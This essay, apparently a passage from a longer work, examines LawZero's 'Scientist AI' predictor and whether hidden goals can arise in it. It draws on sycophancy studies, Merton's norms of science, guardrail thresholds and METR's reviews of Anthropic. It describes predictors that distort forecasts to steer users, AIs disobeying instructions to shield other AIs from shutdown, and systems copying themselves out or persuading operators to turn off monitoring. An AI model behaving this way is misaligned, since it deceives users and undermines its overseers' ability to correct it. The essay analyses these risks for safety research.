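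Defenders of predictive AI reply that the second search uses capacity without improving predictions of the past, so training should tend to leave it out. That seems to me the more likely result of ordinary training on records, but the argument is about tendencies and falls well short of establishing a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues add that a hidden goal can do serious harm only through coordinated errors, which the training objective penalizes. But the penalty may be tiny. If training covers a billion equally weighted questions and a harmful plan needs 10,000 wrong answers, those answers make up 0.001% of the total weight. The design therefore requires a minimum training weight for questions about harm. Even then, the objective has to penalize errors on questions whose correct answers nobody knows.

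### Random networks and trained ones

Critics also doubt that we can infer much about the result of training from how rare dangerous networks are before it. Suppose developers drew random parameters, instead of using gradient descent, until they found a network that predicted extremely well. Few people would trust that network more than one trained by gradient descent. Yet R_shell is an upper limit on how often this procedure would produce a dangerous predictor, so the safety argument works only if that rate is tiny.

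One reply is that most of the ways a good predictor can be slightly wrong have nothing to do with any particular harm. This is convincing for scattered errors but less so for a network with a goal, because a single goal, like a single flaw, could cause thousands of coordinated errors. The two sides disagree about how many low-loss networks contain such a goal, and counting the possible patterns of error does not settle that.

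Another criticism is that several models of the world may fit the data equally well, and a very intelligent system could choose the one whose answers serve its interests. The exact posterior rules this out because the prior and the evidence determine the weight of every model. A real network only approximates the posterior, which leaves some room for such a choice, so the bound has to cover whatever choice the network makes.

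### Predictions and moves

A developer can train a network to rate chess moves by quality. The network is a predictor if the developer calls its highest-rated output a "rating", but it seems to be an agent if the developer calls the same output a "move". Critics conclude that the distinction lies in the label, not the network, so calling a system a predictor cannot make it safe.

The labels do not show whether the network aims to win or only rates moves, but how it responds to the use of its ratings might. Suppose the network gives one move a 60% chance of winning and another 40%, and its owner, who wants to lose to a child, always plays the lower-rated move. A network that only rates moves would still report 60% and 40%, and the owner would play the worse move. A network that aimed to win, and understood what the owner was doing, would swap the two numbers so the owner would play the better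 move. The dangerous property is changing an output in whatever way brings about the same result.

Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, so they can accept much of the objection. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he himself intends to turn the predictor into an agent, by asking it how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal without causing harm. He needs the predictor to answer such questions honestly, as the first chess network does. The objection therefore doesn't refute the safety argument, but that argument covers little once someone acts on the answers automatically.

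### Learning without experiments

Some critics think a predictor trained only on records will be too weak to compete. Correlations in data often fit several causal explanations, and a system that can run experiments can find out which is right. Bengio answered on 80,000 Hours that the predictor can learn from records of other people's experiments. It can also estimate how much a new experiment would reveal, so the scaffold can choose which to run.

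This would work for much of science, but it makes the training rule harder to keep. Bengio and colleagues warn that their argument no longer applies if developers train the predictor on feedback from its own interactions with the world. A lab whose predictor was falling behind its competitors' agents would be under pressure to train it that way. Whether the lab would keep to the rule is a separate question from whether a stake can arise without a reward.

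### Evidence from systems that people have trained

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, reports the best-known early experiment on this problem. The researchers studied learners that can change the data they later receive, as a news recommender can by changing its users' tastes. In a simple test, a learner repeatedly chose between an action that gave more immediate reward and one that gave less but improved its situation in the next round. Its objective counted only immediate reward, so it should always have chosen the first action.

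Some learners nevertheless came to choose the second action. This happened when an outer process compared many learners and copied the most successful ones. It also sometimes happened without an outer process, when the learners used a standard method called Q-learning. Regularly moving the learners between copies of the environment removed the effect, because they no longer benefited from the changes they had made.

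This result supports Bengio's rule against selecting predictors by results, since the training procedure reintroduced an incentive that the objective left out. But in every case the learners' actions affected the data they later learned from, so the experiment does not show that a stake can arise in a predictor trained on a fixed dataset. Hudson's simulation has the same limitation.

There is more evidence on *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested. They also found that people tended to rate answers more highly when the answers agreed with the user. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and that users rated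 the flattering answers more highly.

These results mainly concern systems trained on outcomes, not a predictor trained without ratings. But Sharma and colleagues also found some sycophancy before the reward stage of training, so ratings cannot explain all of it. People often agree with each other in writing, and a model that imitates them will do the same.

Imitation may also produce more serious goals. Bengio described on 80,000 Hours how AI systems have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He thinks they learned this from human writing, since protecting another system does not obviously help a model earn rewards. That is plausible, but such systems have usually been trained by both imitation and reward, so the causes are hard to separate. If he is right, this behavior counts against ordinary language models even without reward training, and makes contextualized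 data more important to his own design.

LawZero's work on the Scientist AI has so far produced more theory than evidence about hidden goals. In July, LawZero announced the safety argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and proposed experiments to test its assumptions. Bengio had outlined two kinds of experiment in the 80,000 Hours interview. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, they would retrain a larger existing model and measure whether it becomes less deceptive as training continues.

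He also mentioned an early result that most of the openly available models his team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training, whatever the training data. He takes this as a sign that their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether the new objective itself reduces a model's abilities. A fair comparison would give a second copy of the model the same amount of further training on ordinary text.

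### Results that would move each side

Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band of loss should reduce confidence in the bound. Bengio and colleagues propose this test themselves and accept that it could refute a claim that R_shell is small. They also suggest testing C_bad by checking whether information available during training, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which networks have a harmless stand-in for a dangerous property. If it does, training could favour such networks by accident.

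Passing these tests would prove much less than failing them. If 3,000 independent training runs produced no dangerous predictor, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs would produce one. Showing directly that the rate is below 1 in a billion would take about three billion runs. To argue that the rate is even lower, researchers would have to rely on an understanding of how networks learn.

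An experiment with simulated banks could test the critics' main claim more directly. Researchers could train many small predictors on fixed records of past runs, then test each one on how depositors would react to various forecasts. They would know the right answers because they wrote the simulation. If the direction of the errors varied from one predictor to the next, that would support Bengio's view that nothing in training steers them. If the errors consistently favoured forecasts that make the outcome more certain, and the researchers could rule out ordinary causes such as a gap in the records, the predictors would have developed a preference that nobody rewarded.

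Finding undirected errors in small models should reassure the critics only a little, because they expect goals to emerge when a system becomes capable enough to plan. It should reassure them more if the errors stayed undirected in larger models, particularly once those models could work out which forecasts would score best.

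## Whether disinterest belongs in the predictor or in the rules around it

LawZero wants the predictor itself to be disinterested. Scientists have never been disinterested. They want promotion, prizes and victory over their rivals, yet many of their findings hold up. If the rules scientists work under explain why, developers might do better to put similar rules around a predictor than to look for a training method that leaves it with no interests of its own.

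### Merton's argument

Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, counted disinterestedness among four norms of science. The others were judging claims by impersonal criteria, treating findings as common property, and subjecting every claim to scrutiny. He attributed scientists' behavior to a "distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives". People had credited scientists with a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity and concern for humanity, but Merton thought it was a mistake to look for a special motive.

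The control works because scientists who want recognition have to publish, which lets other experts test their results. Some of those experts are competitors who would enjoy finding a mistake, and scientists caught cheating lose the recognition they wanted. So even someone who cares only about fame has a reason to report honestly. Merton added that many scientists also adopt the norm as their own and would feel guilty about breaking it, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

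This was how he explained what he called the "virtual absence of fraud" in science. He knew of no satisfactory evidence that scientists were more honest than other people, so he credited policing by fellow experts, who can judge the work. He said this policing would fail when scientists address the public, who, like a doctor's patients, usually can't judge the work. The temptation for scientists to abuse their authority then returns.

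Hillmert (2021), in *The "Normative Structure" of Social Science*, also interprets disinterestedness as a feature of the institution, under which scientists may gain only reputation from their work. Critics have questioned whether Merton was describing how science works or only an ideal.

### Evidence against his optimism

In 1974 the sociologist Ian Mitroff published interviews with 42 scientists who had studied the Apollo moon rocks. He found a counter-norm for each of Merton's norms, including one that allowed scientists to pursue their own interests. Some of them thought a strong attachment to a theory was useful because it kept people working on ideas that others would have dropped.

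Anderson, Martinson and De Vries later surveyed more than 3,000 US scientists with government health funding, and reported the results in *Normative Dissonance in Science* (2007). Most respondents endorsed Merton's norms, but they said their own behaviour fell somewhat short and thought their colleagues mostly followed the counter-norms. Surveys of ideals are therefore poor evidence of conduct, a limit that *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* acknowledges in its own survey of norms and counter-norms.

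Disinterestedness may also be hard to define as an ideal. *Why researchers cut corners* asked researchers how often people in their field should behave in 20 ways, five for each norm, and used a statistical analysis to group items that respondents answered alike. The ten items kept in the analysis formed groups for the other three norms but none for disinterestedness. Badly worded items could also produce this result, so it does not show that researchers reject the norm.

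Scientists do commit fraud. In a Dutch survey that Gopalakrishna and colleagues published in 2022, about 4% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years and about 4% had falsified data. The survey used a random draw to hide each person's answer, which makes people more willing to confess. About half of the 6,813 respondents said they often used at least one questionable practice, such as leaving flaws in a study unmentioned. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, so the true rates could be higher or lower. In 2023 journals retracted more than 10,000 papers, a record at the time, many of them from companies that sell fake research.

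These figures contradict Merton's account of how common fraud was, but his explanation of why scientists are honest holds up better. If honesty depends on experts checking each other, we should expect more dishonesty where few people check, and scientists seldom repeat each other's work. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* describes a finding by Sacco and colleagues that researchers were more willing to use a questionable practice if they thought their profession accepted it. This also fits Merton's view that the institution shapes conduct.

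### What the controls assume

Merton's controls act on identifiable people with careers. A scientist who fakes a result risks losing the next job as well as the paper. Developers can copy a predictor, retrain it or replace it under the same name, so it has no career to lose, and the Scientist AI's predictor would keep no record of the previous question. Sanctions can still affect the company behind a predictor, provided somebody can trace a bad forecast to something the company did.

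Sanctions seem harder to apply to the predictor. They work by making honesty serve a person's interests, and a disinterested predictor has none. Developers could discard predictors with poor published records, but LawZero's training rule forbids such selection by consequences. Developers therefore can't simply add Merton's controls to a predictor trained LawZero's way, because applying them would give it an interest of its own.

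The controls also depend on the people checking a result being about as able as the person who produced it. If a predictor became far better than any human expert, every expert would be in the position of Merton's layperson. Experts could still check a formal proof they couldn't have found themselves, but not a forecast of how voters would react to a policy nobody has tried. Other predictors could replace human peers, though they may share the first one's errors.

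Correction can also be slow. Fourteen years passed between the original article on Study 329 and its reanalysis, and a widely used predictor could answer billions of questions in that time.

A predictor is in one respect easier to police than a scientist. An inspector can ask it the same question in a thousand wordings, go back to an earlier copy, or examine what happens inside the network. The predictor will have no memory of the last inspection, although it may still detect that it is being inspected.

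### The case for building disinterest in

Outside checks work best on answers that people can verify, but a predictor with a hidden goal would do the most harm by biasing answers they can't. If training keeps a predictor from forming preferences, it protects both kinds of answer, because the predictor has no reason to distort any forecast, including one for 2080 that nobody can check yet.

Institutions also learn mainly from failures, and some failures might leave them unable to respond with the usual sanctions. The harms that Bengio and colleagues have in mind include a system reducing people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down, for instance by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to turn off monitoring.

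A disinterested predictor would also mean that only people and companies had interests at stake. Courts, journals and regulators have long experience in dealing with such interests, but no experience with an interested party that is cleverer than its inspectors.

### The case for relying on institutions

Science became fairly reliable without anyone learning to produce or recognise disinterested scientists. Developers may be unable to recognise a disinterested predictor either, because LawZero's symmetry condition is hard to certify and its safety bound is hard to compute. With an outside check, someone who finds that a predictor's forecasts about banks are wrong can have it withdrawn without knowing whether the cause was a hidden goal, missing data or a programming error.

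Rules also have to cover what people do with the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues expect the Scientist AI to need restrictions and regulations on access, because people could misuse even a perfectly neutral one. For a public version, they suggest limiting users to factual questions and barring questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Read literally, the second limit would also rule out asking how depositors will react to a forecast.

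LawZero's design is partly institutional. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the split between generator and estimator to the separation of powers, with the estimator as a court that impartially evaluates charges brought by the police. Legal systems try to appoint impartial judges, but they also rely on public hearings, appeals, and rules on when a judge must step aside.

The comparison with science suggests building disinterest into both the predictor and the rules around it, which is probably right while nobody can confirm that the predictor is neutral. It also raises the question of what an impartial predictor could decide on its own. Philosophers have debated the same question about scientists since the 1950s.

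### Values in science

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot leave value judgments to other people. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner said we should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

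Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child needs more certainty that the batch is safe than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey, so no single verdict suits both. But both can use the same probability, because each can combine it with their own view of how bad each mistake would be. LawZero's predictor would do the job that Jeffrey gave to scientists.

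Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% rather than 35% is accepting a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is. The scientist could be wrong about this too, and how carefully to check it depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

A Bayesian can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Given the evidence and the prior, the posterior is the same however serious a mistake would be. That seems a good answer for the exact posterior, but a real network only approximates it, so developers have to decide when the approximation is good enough to stop training. They also decide how much weight each kind of question gets. Because the Scientist AI's design sets a minimum weight for questions about harm, what people count as harm affects which questions the predictor answers most accurately. Developers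 also choose how large a safety margin the guardrail should allow for the predictor's errors. These are all judgements of the kind Rudner described, even though the system reports only probabilities.

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples is a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Someone more worried about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm has reason to count a borderline slide as showing a tumour.

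The Scientist AI's data would contain many borderline cases too, and it is designed to treat every doubtful record as a claim rather than a measurement. This sometimes wastes a good measurement, but treating doubtful records as measurements would sometimes enter a falsehood as fact. The designers judged the second mistake to be worse, and that judgment will influence every answer that depends on such records.

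Douglas later distinguished two roles for values. In a direct role, a value serves as a reason to believe something, as when a company concludes that a drug is safe because it wants to sell it. In an indirect role, a value only helps people decide how much evidence is enough. Douglas rejects the direct role when scientists judge evidence, but thinks the indirect role is legitimate and unavoidable. LawZero's training method aims to keep values out of the direct role, but people's values would still have an indirect role in how they build and use the predictor.

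Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that objectivity belongs to communities rather than individuals. Evidence supports a hypothesis only together with background assumptions, and people seldom notice assumptions that everyone around them shares. A community can expose these assumptions if it has public places for criticism, shared standards, members who respond to criticism, and a fair hearing for people outside the dominant group. On this view, a predictor with no stake in the outcome could still lack objectivity, because its prior is a large set of background assumptions. Developers could invite critics to propose other priors, then publish how much the answers change. For example, if one reasonable prior gives a bank a 2% chance of failing and another gives it 20%, readers should see both figures.

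Fornasiere and colleagues cite Longino with approval. They want the predictor to be detached, but they do not think human science should aim for the same detachment, because scientists' involvement in human affairs is "a condition of responsibility". They are not yet sure that AI can handle such responsibility, so they want the predictor to be more like a witness. LawZero and its philosophical critics therefore disagree less than they might seem to, but this approach leaves much of the responsibility to the people who use the predictor's testimony.

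### What people still have to choose

People choose the Scientist AI's prior, its dataset and the questions it is asked. They also choose which harmful event the guardrail checks for and the level of risk at which it blocks an answer. A regulator who asks only about poisonings will get no warning of a bank run, even if the predictor is honest.

Bengio and colleagues say that humans should define the harmful event because choosing what counts as harm is a normative decision. The designers can describe the event in ordinary language, and the predictor can consider several readings of that description, so the guardrail may block an answer that is dangerous on only one of them. They admit that choosing the right event is very difficult. A definition that withstood a system looking for loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI. They hope an imperfect definition will be enough,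 because they do not train the predictor to pursue or avoid the event.

The predictor can't make this choice for them. On a contested moral question, its data would record who said what, and Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that it would find the moral truth.

The blocking threshold is easier to examine because it is a number. Suppose the harmful event is a mass poisoning in the next year, and someone asks a question about pesticides. The predictor puts the chance of a poisoning at 1% if the scaffold withholds the answer and 1.2% if it releases it. The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds:

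ln(0.012/0.988) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.18

A developer who set the threshold at 0.1 will withhold the answer and one who set it at 0.3 will release it, even though they use the same predictor and may agree about the probabilities.

They disagree about how bad a poisoning is compared with going without the answer. Releasing the answer raises the risk of a poisoning by 0.2 percentage points, or 1 chance in 500, so withholding it is better only if a poisoning would be more than 500 times as bad as going without the answer. Jeffrey would say that making this comparison is not the scientist's job, and it isn't the predictor's job either.

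With a threshold in log-odds, the trade-off between the harm and losing the answer also differs for rare and common harms. The table shows how much risk an answer can add before a threshold of 0.1 blocks it. The last column shows how many times worse the harm would have to be than losing the answer for that limit to be exactly right.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm at the limit | Added risk at the limit | How many times worse the harm would have to be |
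|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01105% | 1 in 95,000 | 95,000 |
| 1% | 1.104% | 1 in 960 | 960 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1 in 40 | 40 |

The rule is very strict about harms that are already unlikely and lenient about likely ones. That may suit catastrophes, which are rare and terrible, but it also makes the outcome depend on how the harmful event is worded. Suppose the designers replace "mass poisoning" with "any serious poisoning or chemical accident", which has a 50% chance of happening anyway. The pesticide answer still adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, but the log-odds now rise by only 0.008, so the guardrail releases the answer. A developer who wanted to release more answers could define harm more broadly, which would look like extra caution.

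Bengio and colleagues point out that the method also assumes withholding an answer is the safe option. This assumption is reasonable for instructions that could help a poisoner, but not for a warning that could prevent a poisoning. Cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

Designers must also set a limit on the total risk that the predictor may add over its whole deployment. A lower limit allows less risk but classes more predictors as dangerous, which can weaken the guarantee that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't try to resolve it.

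### The developer's stake

The people making these choices may have a financial or professional stake in them. A company that sells access to a predictor earns more if the guardrail blocks fewer answers and if outsiders believe the system is safe. A non-profit such as LawZero has no shares to sell, but its researchers' reputations depend partly on whether their theory works. Science's rules can be applied to these stakes almost unchanged because they were made for people and organisations.

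Disclosure is the simplest of these rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials of how access to AI changes people's performance. Under one of them, researchers should say who controlled the design, analysis and publication. They should also report any funding or in-kind support, including free use of a model, and flag support from the company whose product they are testing. Such support could subtly affect which tasks they set and which outcomes they measure.

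Disclosure would show readers where a stake exists, but not whether it changed the result, and people tend not to discount advice enough when the adviser has a stake. It would also miss studies that a company decided not to support. Under the framework, researchers should therefore also share their data and materials, have an independent party verify the work, and let others repeat it. They should make strong claims only when the work has passed such checks. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

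An evaluator with access to a company's internal data can find more. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how fast Anthropic was improving its Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

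Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that report in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, as were many of the choices in Study 329, but readers could not have known how close the figure was to two.

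METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. As with the pesticide question, people can agree that a risk is low and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold for action.

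Readers can't check METR's work in the same way, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That may well be a good reason, but outsiders can't test it. METR kept the right to say whether redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. This kind of review provides the expert scrutiny that Merton described, but it lacks the public results.

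METR has possible conflicts of its own. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free use of the company's models for the work. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided similar access. A company that disliked a report could refuse access next time. METR has still criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of problems with an internal survey's size and questions. But published criticism can't show what an evaluator decided not to say. The February report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

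Legally required audits would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill. Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. If the developers choose and pay the auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient, like accountants who hope to sell consulting to the firms they audit.

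A good auditor with full access could catch many breaches of the rules for a predictor, such as an undeclared training run or a quiet change to the guardrail's threshold. The same auditor could easily miss a goal that arose within the network and left no trace in the records. Auditing a developer against its own rules would also do little to establish whether those rules are good. If the developer has defined harm so narrowly that the guardrail hardly ever blocks an answer, the auditor will still find the records in order.
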